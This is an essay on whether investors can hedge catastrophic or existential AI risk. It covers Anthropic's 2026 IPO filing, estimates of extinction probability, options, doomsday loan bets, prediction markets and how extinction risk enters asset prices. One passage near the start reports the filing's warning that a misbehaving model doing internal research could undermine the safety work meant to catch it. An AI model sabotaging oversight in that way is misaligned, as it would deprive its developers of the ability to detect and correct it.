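# Can investors hedge catastrophic AI risk?

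## What owners of AI shares stand to lose

Investors hedge by taking a position that gains when another holding loses, which reduces their total loss. Farmers hedge against falling grain prices, and airlines hedge against rising fuel prices. Whether the owners of AI companies can hedge against a catastrophe caused by AI is a harder question, partly because "catastrophe" could mean a lawsuit that ruins one company, a political ban on the whole industry, or the death of everyone. The question also matters to many people who never chose to invest in AI, because they own shares in AI developers through pension plans and through index funds, which buy shares in every company on a published list.

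Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. American law requires a company that wants to sell shares to the public to file a prospectus disclosing what could hurt the investment. Unusually, the cover says that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the "pecuniary interests" of stockholders against the interests of people its conduct affects, and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

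The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 start on page 26 and fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Those of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and went public in June, fill 38. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems, without enough safeguards and oversight, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponize them or let them act with great autonomy. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the concern exists even "within our organization". It also highlights the less dramatic warning that Claude models now write much of Anthropic's code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research, so a model that misbehaves inside the company could damage the work meant to catch it.

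The 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing are weak evidence of how seriously the company takes extinction. Long lists of risks are normal in such filings, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies also have a legal motive to over-disclose, because shareholders can sue over an omitted danger. Most of the pages concern ordinary matters such as customers, computing power and staff. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the passages on existential risk are brief and in the passive voice, and that the filing as a whole plays down the danger so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company.

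Investors bought anyway, at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic had proposed. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, their first day of trading, and closed at $97.17 (WPXI, *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*). By the time the sale closed a day later, Anthropic and some earlier holders had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, paid another $26 billion for non-voting stock. Index funds may soon buy too, since the shares could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

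### What a share is, and where its losses stop

A share is a fraction of the ownership of a company. Its holder receives a slice of whatever profits the company pays out, and usually a vote. (At Anthropic the vote counts for little: one special share, which belongs to the seven co-founders' holding company, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust elects most of the directors.) If the company fails, the holder also has a claim on the remains, but a claim that comes last, after lenders, employees, tax authorities and anyone to whom a court has awarded damages. Write V for the value of everything the company owns and D for everything it owes. What the shareholders have between them is then

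max(V − D, 0).

The zero in that formula is limited liability. When debts exceed assets, creditors cannot pursue the shareholders for the difference. Someone who bought 100 Anthropic shares at the offer price put in $8,300, and $8,300 is the most that those shares can cost her, even if Claude does a trillion dollars' worth of damage. (If she borrowed the money she still owes the lender, but that debt comes from the loan and not from the share.)

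Authors sued Anthropic for training its models on pirated books, and the damages they sought could have run into the trillions, as Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* recounts. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for at least $1.5 billion, less than 1% of its valuation at the time. If the case had gone to trial and produced an award in the trillions, shareholders would have lost their entire investment but no more, and most of the award would have gone unpaid.

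Limited liability shifts losses beyond the value of a shareholder's stake to the people the company harmed, or to taxpayers if a government steps in. It limits only what she can lose on her shares. In a large enough disaster, she could also lose her job, her home, her children or her own life, and limited liability does not protect her against those losses.

### Five outcomes

Prospectuses group "catastrophic or existential" risks together, but the two words describe very different situations for an investor, because someone may be left to pay a claim after a catastrophe. This section therefore separates five outcomes.

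A company disaster is a loss confined mainly to one AI developer, such as a ruinous lawsuit or a security failure. The lawsuit brought by authors could have become one. Competitors may not be harmed, and may gain the developer's customers.

An industry shutdown is an accident or political decision that halts or sharply restricts AI development and so harms all AI-exposed firms together. Anthropic told investors that it could be hurt this way through no fault of its own, since a serious incident at any leading developer might bring "sweeping regulatory responses". A shutdown could also hurt the owners of chipmakers and data centers. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease, nearly all of them for computing power and infrastructure, at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Suppliers expect that money as revenue, but they might not collect all of it if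 Anthropic could no longer sell its models.

Displacement is an outcome in which AI works properly and raises total output but cuts the typical household's income and consumption. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the founders as saying that AI may bring economic disruption like that of earlier technologies "but greater in magnitude". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could replace up to half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Displacement is the only one of the five outcomes in which the shares might do very well.

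A survivable catastrophe does very large harm to people and the economy but leaves markets, courts and governments functioning. One example would be a biological weapon that a terrorist group designed with a model's help and that killed millions. An extinction-level outcome is human extinction, or a collapse so complete that no payer, court or market remains. The boundary between the two depends less on the number of dead than on whether anyone can still enforce a contract.

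The entries below give the likely direction of each effect, assuming the owner holds a mixed portfolio and works for a living.

| Outcome | The AI share | The rest of the portfolio | The owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company disaster | Falls sharply, perhaps to zero | Barely moves; rival developers may gain | Loses the stake at most; keeps job and other savings |
| Industry shutdown | Falls along with every other developer's | Chipmakers, cloud companies and data-center lenders fall too; firms far from AI hold up better | Poorer, and perhaps jobless if she works in the industry |
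| Displacement | May rise a great deal, unless competition or taxes take the profits | Mixed: firms that save on labor gain, firms that sell to wage earners lose | May lose her wages while her shares go up |
| Survivable catastrophe | Near zero for the firm at fault; other developers probably fall on new restrictions | Most shares fall; safe government bonds may hold | Possibly injured, bereaved or out of work; if alive, able to collect what others owe her |
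| Extinction-level outcome | Has no price, because there is no market | The same | Dead, or alive with nobody to pay her and nothing to buy |

A single event can move from one category to another. The theft of an AI model starts as a company disaster, but it becomes an industry shutdown if Congress reacts, and a survivable catastrophe if the thieves use the model to cause widespread harm. A hedge that an investor bought against the company disaster may be worthless within days if the event grows in this way.

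### How likely the last row is

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and some of the best-known ones concern different events. In September 2025 Amodei put a 25% chance on AI going "really, really badly", which included the destabilization of society and severe misuse as well as threats to human existence. Nolan reports Amodei's figure as a 10% to 25% chance of AI destroying humanity. Extinction is only one of the outcomes Amodei described, so 25% is better read as a ceiling on his estimate for extinction than as the estimate itself. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the probability that AI kills humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

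Surveys cover a wider group than these individuals, who chose to speak. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so its probability should be no higher. The higher median suggests that many respondents had no settled number in mind.

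*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, describes their 2022 forecasting tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record on short-range questions) spent months making forecasts, reading one another's reasons and trying to change one another's minds. The debate did little to close the gap between AI specialists and superforecasters. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

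The estimates differ partly because the questions do. Some cover only extinction while others include disempowerment, and some look ten years ahead while others look eight decades ahead. Who answers also matters. People who work on AI safety presumably entered the field because they rate the danger highly, and only a minority of the researchers Grace and colleagues invited replied. The rest of the spread seems to reflect real disagreement about method. Superforecasters tend to start from how often predicted disasters have happened, and no prediction of human extinction has come true. The worried specialists start from an argument about what very capable systems would do and consider that track record irrelevant. No data yet shows which starting point is better. Both studies also predate the models and security incidents of 2026.

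For an investor, the useful figure is the annual extinction probability, the chance that an extinction-level outcome happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If that chance is a constant p, the probability of extinction within n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Hubinger's 10% in ten years is then equivalent to about 1.05% a year, the specialists' 3% over the 78 years to 2100 to about 0.04%, and the superforecasters' figure to about 0.005%. Hubinger's annual figure is more than two hundred times the superforecasters'. A constant rate is surely a simplification, since nobody expects the danger to be the same in 2027 as in 2090.

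### Hedging, diversifying and insuring

Investors have three standard ways to limit a loss, and everyday speech mixes them up. Take the owner of 100 shares at $83 again.

An investor who owns AI shares can hedge with a put option, a contract giving her the right to sell an asset at a set price. Suppose her shares trade at $83, and she pays $6 a share for the right to sell at $80. If the price drops to $20, she loses $63 on each share, but the option is worth $60, so she is down $9 a share after the option's cost. The hedge works only if she can find someone willing to sell her the option, and if that seller is still solvent when she exercises it.

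If she diversifies instead, she spreads her money over many companies, so that Anthropic makes up, say, 1% of what she owns. Its complete collapse then costs her 1%. She receives no payout, so diversifying protects her only if the other 99% doesn't collapse at the same time.

An insurer agrees to cover a specified loss in return for a premium. Ordinary policies cover injury, property or legal claims, but not a fall in a share price, so in practice the AI developer buys the insurance and its shareholders benefit indirectly. Insurers can pay claims because they collect premiums from thousands of customers who do not all suffer losses at once. Anthropic says in the prospectus that it doubts insurers could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Unlike insurance, an option pays according to the share price, whether or not its holder has suffered a loss.

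For a company disaster, all three can work. They begin to fail at different points further down the table, and for different reasons.

### How investors reacted

In early September 2026, before the prospectus was public, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that the leading laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger supported him, citing his own 10% estimate. Reporters then asked investors whether the warnings worried them, which was the first time Wall Street had to give its view.

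Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, answered "No" in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* when asked whether the possibility of a company ending civilization comes up in his meetings. There is a respectable argument for leaving it out. A rating agency judges whether a borrower will repay, and if no one is left alive, the best and worst bonds are worth the same. thezvi made the same point when comparing Anthropic's securities, writing that the stock and the bond "perform identically" if AI kills everyone. The risk of extinction therefore doesn't help an investor choose between them, but it may still matter to other decisions, such as how much to save or whether to finance the technology at all.

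Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence went further and saw the warnings as good for sales. If AI is that dangerous, companies and governments must spend on AI to defend themselves, so optional spending becomes necessary. This may well be right as a revenue forecast, as long as the feared harm doesn't happen, but it assumes that frightened governments will respond by buying. They could instead restrict sales, or the White House could take a stake in the company and dilute other shareholders, which the investor Paul Kedrosky reported some of his peers feared.

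Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, expects smaller operational or security failures with real financial consequences. His example is CrowdStrike, the security firm that lost a good part of its market value after it shipped a faulty software update. That was a company disaster, and someone managing money over the next few quarters is probably right to watch for another. But Malek can learn little from it about an industry shutdown, in which there would be no healthy competitor to switch into.

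The four professionals quoted are too few to represent the market, and Kedrosky himself described investors as "all over the map". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) treated the matter as comedy, with a mock prospectus that invites buyers to estimate the company's "terminal value" and then retracts the word. Analysts use the term for everything a company will earn after the last year they forecast in detail, and those later earnings usually account for most of the price of a young, fast-growing company.

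Axios ended its account by saying, "Existential risk is hard to hedge." A stronger claim worth testing is that an extinction-level outcome has no known hedge, meaning that nobody can point to a holding or contract on sale today that would leave its owner better off in that outcome than if she had never bought it. One counterexample would refute this claim. It leaves open whether an investor could profit in the months or years before extinction, when other people begin to believe that it is coming.

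## Why no contract can pay out after extinction

A hedge helps its owner only if four things hold when the loss comes. The hedge must have a payoff in that outcome. If the payoff is a promise, whoever made it (the counterparty) must still be able to pay. Exchanges, banks and courts must be working well enough to settle the trade and force an unwilling counterparty to pay. The owner must also be alive to use the money.

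Life insurance looks like an exception to the last requirement because the insured person is dead when the money arrives, but she buys it for the people who will receive it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a study of how extinction risk affects impatience, treats children similarly, as a partial hedge against one's own death. Having children doesn't hedge extinction, because they would die too.

### Options, swaps, gold, land and bunkers

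The investor who bought the right to sell her AI shares at $80 holds a put option that gains value if an engineered pandemic kills millions and the shares collapse. But she collects only if trading resumes and the clearing house, which guarantees both sides of a listed option, is still solvent.

The seller of a credit default swap covers the buyer's loss if a named borrower fails to repay its debts. A swap on a data-center company's bonds would gain value in the same pandemic, but its seller may be a bank that is losing money on loans to other data centers. Gold kept at home has no counterparty. Farmland and bunkers are useful in themselves, but their owner depends on the police or her neighbors to keep other people out.

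If an extinction-level outcome kills everyone, all five of these holdings fail because no owner is left. If it is instead a collapse that leaves some people alive but no payer, court or market, a few of the holdings still have some use.

| Holding | Survivable catastrophe | Collapse with some survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Put option on AI shares | Gains as the shares fall; pays if the clearing house is solvent and trading resumes | Worthless, with no exchange and no seller |
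| Credit default swap on an AI company's debt | Gains when the borrower defaults, unless the seller defaults too | Worthless, with no seller and no court |
| Gold | May hold its value or rise | Useful only if someone with food to spare wants gold |
| Farmland | Produces food and rent while property law holds | Feeds the owner if she can reach it, work it and defend it |
| Bunker | Shelters the owner through the worst months | May keep the owner alive until supplies run out |

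The bunker is the strongest candidate in the last column, and it need not be very expensive. Robin Hanson's *Compare Refuge, Resort* gives the example of a $2 million shelter that holds 36 people with air, water, food and power for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year. Hanson, an economist, was writing about disasters in general, and four years of supplies would help in a pandemic or a long power grid failure. If an AI system had killed everyone outside and was still operating, the supplies would help only if it missed or ignored the shelter, and nobody has evidence to judge how likely that is.

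The claim that an extinction-level outcome has no known hedge is too strong if it covers a total collapse that some people survive. A survivor may well be better off for having bought a shelter or a farm. But she would have to use it herself, because nobody would be left to honor a contract, and it would not restore the value of her AI shares. The claim still holds if everyone dies, unless a contract could pay in advance.

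### What an extra dollar is worth when nobody can spend it

Financial economists price assets with a rule that makes the fourth requirement precise:

P = E[m·x].

Here P is the price today, x is what the asset pays in each possible outcome, and m is the worth of an extra dollar in that outcome compared with a dollar now. E means the average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With separate outcomes s that have probabilities π, the rule becomes

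P = Σ πₛ mₛ xₛ.

An extra dollar matters more to people who have become poor, so m is high in bad outcomes. An asset that pays in those outcomes therefore sells for more than its average payout, which is why investors accept losing money on most put options.

To put a number on m, economists usually assume that a household gets utility u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) from consuming an amount c, where γ measures its aversion to risk. The utility of one more dollar is then c^(−γ). Leaving aside a small discount for waiting, m is the ratio of that quantity in the outcome to its value today:

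m = (c in the outcome / c today)^(−γ).

*The Geoengineering Put* (2026), which prices the risk that a climate-engineering program suddenly stops, uses the same ratio for a sudden fall in consumption.

With γ = 4, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much after a 25% fall in consumption as before it, 16 times as much after a 50% fall, 10,000 times as much after a 90% fall, and 100 million times as much after a 99% fall. By this formula, a contract with a one-in-a-million chance of paying $1 after a 99% fall should sell for $100. Few people would pay $100 for a remote chance of $1, so the formula gives strange prices even for disasters that everyone survives.

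The utility formula breaks down when consumption is zero. An extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable, so the correct price of a promise to pay one cent after extinction would be infinite, however unlikely extinction was. If γ is 1 or more, utility also falls to minus infinity. (When γ is exactly 1, economists replace the formula with the logarithm of c, which has the same problem.) A household facing any chance of extinction would then have an expected utility of minus infinity, so it could not prefer a 0.01% risk to a 50% one.

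Setting consumption to zero after extinction is wrong, because zero consumption describes a living person who has nothing to eat and would value a dollar highly. The ratio m compares someone's need for money in two situations, so it is undefined when nobody is alive in the second. The extinction term therefore has to be removed from the sum.

The price formula for AI shares in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) has no term for extinction, even though the model sets consumption after extinction to zero. In the model, a sudden jump in AI productivity can happen in any period with probability p, and a fraction ξ of such jumps cause extinction. The formula has only a term for no jump, weighted by 1 − p, and a term for a jump that people survive, weighted by p(1 − ξ). Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents build the model and write most of the paper from his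 outline. In a preface he wrote himself, he lists the zero consumption among the agents' minor mathematical errors and says consumption in extinction is "more cleanly modeled as undefined".

One could also set m to zero after extinction, because money is worth nothing to the dead, and the price would be the same. But readers might take the zero to mean that extinction does no harm, when it means only that no payment could make up for it. The risk of extinction can still affect prices, because it lowers the chance that an asset's owner will be alive to collect.

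### Paying before the end

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet about extinction with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects advanced systems to kill everyone. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, he paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned" AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the bet, the world has not ended as long as biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". If either man dies, his heirs take over the claim or, provided they inherited more than $200, the debt.

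To see when this is a good deal for Yudkowsky, let p be his probability that AI ends the world in time. Let r be the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, at which he discounts later payments. He receives $100 now. In 13 years he expects to repay (1 − p) × $200, which is worth (1 − p) × 200/(1 + r)¹³ today. Setting this equal to 100 and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

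p = 1 − 100(1 + r)¹³/200.

At a real interest rate of zero, he needs to put the chance of doom above 50%. At 2% the threshold is about 35%, and at 4% about 17%. The threshold reaches zero just below 5.5%, because $100 invested at that rate doubles in 13 years anyway.

Caplan could ignore p almost entirely. Extinction would have made a government bond worthless too, so he only had to compare the bet with the bond in a world that survives. He described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He also said he would gladly have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

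Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet is weak evidence of his own p. In a comment under Caplan's post, he said that he had just lost two bets, each worth thousands of dollars, while Caplan kept winning his. He wanted Caplan's winning record on the side of human survival, and he cautioned that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the odds.

Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked in the same comments, "How is this different from any other loan?" It differs only in the publicity it received. If the world ended before a mortgage was paid off, that borrower would never pay the balance either. A put option moves money from outcomes in which the shares do well to outcomes in which they do badly. Yudkowsky, by contrast, received his $100 in 2017 regardless of the outcome. Extinction would bring him no more money, and it would cancel his debt only when he was no longer alive to pay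 it or worry about it.

The loan moves spending from 2030 to 2017, so it benefits the borrower only if he spends the money. If he leaves it in the bank, he dies with $100 more in his account. If he spends it, he has a slightly better life before extinction, and on a generous reading this counts against the claim that nothing leaves its owner better off in extinction. The loan wouldn't compensate a shareholder for her shares or for anything else she loses, and she could get the same effect without a lender by selling some of her shares and spending the proceeds.

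### Why so few people make this trade

Later versions of the bet have been larger and much more expensive for the pessimist. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes paying €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development. Greg Colbourn, who supports PauseAI, agreed to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027. That is a real interest rate of about 21% a year.

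Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay because of extinction, so by his own estimate he roughly broke even. Vasco Grilo thought the annual extinction risk was one in ten million and worried much more about default. He calculated that he needed to expect to receive at least 60% of the promised money for the bet to match a 5% real return on shares.

Readers of the forum where Grilo announced the bet told Colbourn that an ordinary loan would cost less. He answered that banks had turned him down because he had no stable income. He also wanted to show publicly that he was serious, and he believed that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more to prevent extinction than twice as much in 2028. He might have accepted poor financial terms for these reasons, so the terms are poor evidence of his beliefs.

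In 2026 Colbourn made a second bet of this kind, this time with Caplan. Caplan paid $250 up front, and Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) wrote that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and argued that they obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

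His argument has some force against people who expect extinction within a few years, but much less against most of those who worry about it. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance within a decade comes to about 1% a year. For someone who accepts that estimate, the chance of never having to repay a loan is worth roughly one percentage point of interest a year. Many personal loans charge more than one point above what savings earn, so such a person can take the risk quite seriously and still do better by not borrowing.

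Lenders have their own doubts about repayment, which keep the bets small. Colbourn said he was willing to bet up to $250,000 but had not found a good way to guarantee repayment. He had heard that a contract secured on his house probably could not be enforced. Escrow requires a third party that both sides trust to hold the money until the bet is settled. Automated contracts in cryptocurrency would need collateral worth far more than the debt, in case the collateral lost value.

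Collateral also defeats the purpose of the trade. A pessimist who locks up $20,000 to borrow $10,000 has less to spend before extinction than if he had not made the bet. Without collateral, the lender has to trust someone who expects to be dead by the due date. One commenter on Grilo's bet pointed out that a person nearly certain of doom has good reason to spend the repayment money as well. A careful lender should therefore be less willing to lend to more sincere pessimists.

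### Prediction markets on extinction

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, and traders usually read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. A "yes" contract on extinction can never pay anybody, because "no" wins whenever someone is left to settle the contract. The price of "yes" should therefore fall to about zero whether the real risk is 0.004% or 40%, so investors can't use it to estimate that risk.

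*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, derives a more general rule. Suppose that extinction, X, cancels all bets. The break-even price of a contract on some event E is then its probability given that humanity survives:

P(E | no X) = P(E) × (1 − P(X | E)) / (1 − P(X)).

A contract on extinction itself is worth nothing. For contracts on related events, the distortion is usually small. In the essay's example, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would slow AI and cut that year's risk of extinction from 3% to 0.2%, so a contract on the invasion that would otherwise be worth 9 cents is worth 9.27 cents. The pricing rule treats bettors who die as if they had their stakes back, but their money is tied up from the day they bet. The essay proposes betting with borrowed money to address this problem.

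Neither Polymarket nor Kalshi, two large real-money exchanges, listed a market on human extinction when the essay appeared, and its author thinks this is probably largely because winners couldn't collect. Public disgust also matters, even when someone would survive to pay. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reports that Polymarket took down a contract on whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated that year, after at least $650,000 of trading. Critics had objected that people with inside knowledge of military plans could profit.

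Distant dates also bias prices. Page and Clemen (2013) found that prediction-market prices match how often events happen fairly well shortly before a contract expires, but are significantly off for events further away, because traders don't like to tie up money for years. The price of a real-money contract on a catastrophe in 2040 would be hard to interpret even if many people were sure to survive it.

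On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, a question on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 stood at 7%, according to an undated copy of the page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. An almost identical question, which the site would cancel in 2027, stood at 12%. Thin trading may explain some of the gap, but early cancellation also removes the easy profit from betting on survival and waiting, which would tend to raise the percentage.

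### Two attempts at a repair

Hanson proposed selling something that keeps its value until very close to extinction. In *Refuge Markets* he suggested tradable tickets for places in a disaster shelter on particular future dates, along with tickets for a matching resort. In his later version, the resort is as plain as the shelter but offers little protection, and traders can swap one kind of ticket for the other. If traders come to fear a disaster, a shelter ticket should exchange for more resort tickets. Changes in interest rates or general wealth affect both kinds of ticket, so they should roughly cancel out in the exchange rate.

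A ticket holder can sell before the disaster or use the place in the shelter herself, so she doesn't need to collect a payment after everyone is dead. Hanson acknowledged that holders might not arrive in time and that the shelter's managers might turn them away. A commenter thought that people in power would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* describes a deeper obstacle, which is that people are irrational about such risks and a market can do little to correct them, because a trader who ignores extinction makes money every year until it happens.

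A shelter place is worth more than a hotel room only in disasters that the people inside the shelter would survive. If traders expected AI to kill those people too, the ratio of the two prices could stay close to one while the risk of extinction rose.

The other repair pays forecasters without using the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which forecasters give probabilities one after another, each seeing all the earlier ones. After every forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast stands in for the truth, so everyone can be paid without waiting to see whether extinction happens. Most participants earn money according to how much closer they moved the market to that last forecast, and the final few receive a flat fee.

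Honest forecasting is provably an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that participants are rational, don't mind risk and share a common prior, so that they would agree if they had all seen the same evidence. It also assumes that each participant's private information is independent of the others', given the truth.

These assumptions are hard to meet for AI extinction. Ezra Karger, one of the three authors, also helped run the 2022 tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters exchanged arguments for months and still disagreed widely, which is hard to reconcile with a common prior. Many of the specialists have presumably read the same papers, so their information is hardly independent either.

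There is little evidence of how self-resolving markets work in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes such a market as "a bubble without a fundamental value". It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organizers settled on final prices because the replications were taking too long. That market is weak evidence about the method because the traders had expected to be paid on the real results. Even a self-resolving market that worked perfectly would be useless as a hedge, because its payments depend on what the last forecaster thinks about extinction and would be the same whether or not extinction followed.

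## What extinction risk does to prices, interest rates and saving

Extinction risk matters a great deal for the price of a share because most of the share's value comes from dividends the company will pay years or decades from now, when there may be nobody alive to collect them.

### Extinction risk as a discount rate

Investors discount future payments because they could earn a return on the money in the meantime. Suppose a share will pay a dividend D next year, the dividend grows at a rate g, and investors discount at a rate r. The share is then worth

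P = D / (r − g).

Now let p be the annual extinction probability. The chance that anyone collects the dividend due in year t is (1 − p)ᵗ, so each dividend shrinks by that factor on top of the usual discount. For small rates, the sum over all years becomes

P ≈ D / (r − g + p).

The annual probability of extinction adds to the discount rate. Evan Hubinger's figure of 10% within a decade is about 1.05% a year. For a $100 share that pays a $3 dividend, the discount rate minus dividend growth (r − g) is 3%. If the extinction risk stays at 1.05% a year permanently, that gap rises to 4.05% and the share is worth 3/0.0405, or about $74, a cut of 26%.

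If the danger lasts only ten years, the share price falls by about 9%. Dividends due after the tenth year make up roughly three-quarters of the share's value, and each loses 10%, while earlier dividends lose less. At the median AI specialist's figure from the 2022 forecasting tournament, about 0.04% a year, even a permanent risk lowers the price by only 1.3%. At the superforecasters' figure, it lowers the price by less than 0.2%.

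Extinction risk lowers an asset's price more when its payments are further in the future. A share with a dividend yield of 1% loses about half its value to a permanent extinction risk of 1.05% a year, because most of that value comes from distant dividends. Young AI companies are an extreme case, since they may pay no dividends for many years.

These figures hold r and g fixed, which is a strong assumption because AI could also make companies richer. If AI raised both long-run dividend growth and the annual extinction probability by 1.05 percentage points, the two effects would cancel in the formula and the price would not change. A share price alone therefore can't show how much extinction risk investors see.

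### Why bonds fall with shares

A dividend or bond payment due in 2056 is worth something only if someone is alive to receive it, so a given chance of extinction before then reduces the value of both by the same percentage. If the risk of extinction is 1.05% a year, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses 27% of its value, about as much as the share in the example. A one-year government bill loses only 1% because it pays sooner.

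Extinction risk therefore gives an investor some reason to prefer early payments to late ones, but little reason to prefer bonds to shares. If she thinks the market has ignored the risk, she should consider both overpriced, so selling shares to buy bonds that pay out over a similar period won't help her. She can only spend sooner, as the borrowers in the doomsday bets did.

The equal cut depends on extinction being just as likely whether a company does well or badly, which is doubtful for AI developers. In Chen's model, the jumps in AI productivity that enrich the owners of AI shares can also kill everyone. Extinction risk therefore removes some of the shares' best payoffs and narrows the valuation gap between them and other shares. An investor who accepts this has a modest reason to hold fewer AI shares.

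### Losing half is different from losing everything

Economists have studied the pricing of disasters mainly to explain why shares earn so much more than safe bonds. Between 1954 and 2004, shares in seven large rich countries returned an average of 8.7% a year after inflation, against 1.7% for government bills, according to *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro, 2006). Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott had pointed out in 1985 that the standard model could not explain a gap of this size. With ordinary economic ups and downs and a risk aversion γ of 4, the model predicts a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points. To produce a gap of seven points, γ would have to be about 175, which would mean that people were unwilling to own almost anything risky.

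Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 that investors were allowing for rare collapses. Robert Barro estimated the frequency and size of such collapses by counting every fall of at least 15% in output per person in 35 countries during the twentieth century. Excluding postwar demobilizations, he found 60 falls, or about a 1.7% chance per country per year. They ranged from 15% to 64% and averaged 29%. Adding these disasters to the model, with γ still at 4, raises the predicted gap to 3.6 points, or 5.4 after allowing for company debt. The result is sensitive to γ, however, and lowering it to 3 reduces the larger figure to 2.4 points.

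In this model, shares earn more than bonds because bonds do better when people most need money. During the Great Depression, shares in the countries with data lost an average of 15.3% a year after inflation, while bills gained 7.5%. But bills lost value in the world wars, mostly because of inflation. In the Second World War they lost 18% a year, more than shares did. An investor who holds bills as a hedge against a survivable AI catastrophe is betting that it will resemble a depression more than a war.

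Jessica Wachter later built a model in which the probability of disaster changes over time, which helps explain why share prices vary much more than dividends. In all three economists' models, shares earn a higher return because they can lose value in disasters that leave survivors who still need money.

Barro dealt with human extinction in an earlier draft, *Rare Events and the Equity Premium* (2005), which separates partial disasters from "the end of the world", such as all-out nuclear war or an asteroid collision. In that model, a permanent 1% annual chance of the world ending adds one percentage point to the returns on both shares and safe assets, so the gap between them doesn't change. The ratio of share prices to earnings falls from 24.7 to 19.6. Owners earn the extra point only if the world survives, so their return averaged over all outcomes is the same as before. A general collapse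 of property rights has the same effect on prices as extinction.

In the version published in 2006, the model's second danger is partial default on government bills during a disaster, and nuclear conflicts and asteroids are listed as possible economic disasters. The 2006 calculations are therefore poor support for the claim that extinction risk makes shares earn more than bonds, and the draft implies the opposite.

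Mehra and Prescott argued against Rietz that fear of nuclear war must have risen and fallen around events such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, yet interest rates had not moved as his theory predicted. Barro replied that they had mixed up two kinds of disaster. People save more if they fear losing half of what they have, which pushes safe interest rates down, but they save less if they fear that everyone will die, which pushes rates up.

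Let λ be the annual chance of a disaster that destroys a fraction b of consumption. Let ρ be people's ordinary impatience, g now the growth of consumption, and p still the annual extinction probability. Leaving out a small term for normal fluctuations, the safe real interest rate is

r ≈ ρ + γg + p − λ[(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1].

With γ = 3 and a disaster that halves consumption, the square bracket equals 2³ − 1 = 7. A rise of one percentage point in the chance of such a disaster therefore lowers the safe rate by seven percentage points. The same rise in the chance of extinction raises the safe rate by one percentage point.

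AI could plausibly cause either extinction or a collapse in consumption. If investors came to believe in a 1.05% annual chance of extinction and a 0.15% annual chance of an AI catastrophe that halves consumption, the two effects on the safe interest rate would cancel out. The rate could therefore stay the same even if investors were quite worried.

### Whether interest rates reveal what investors expect

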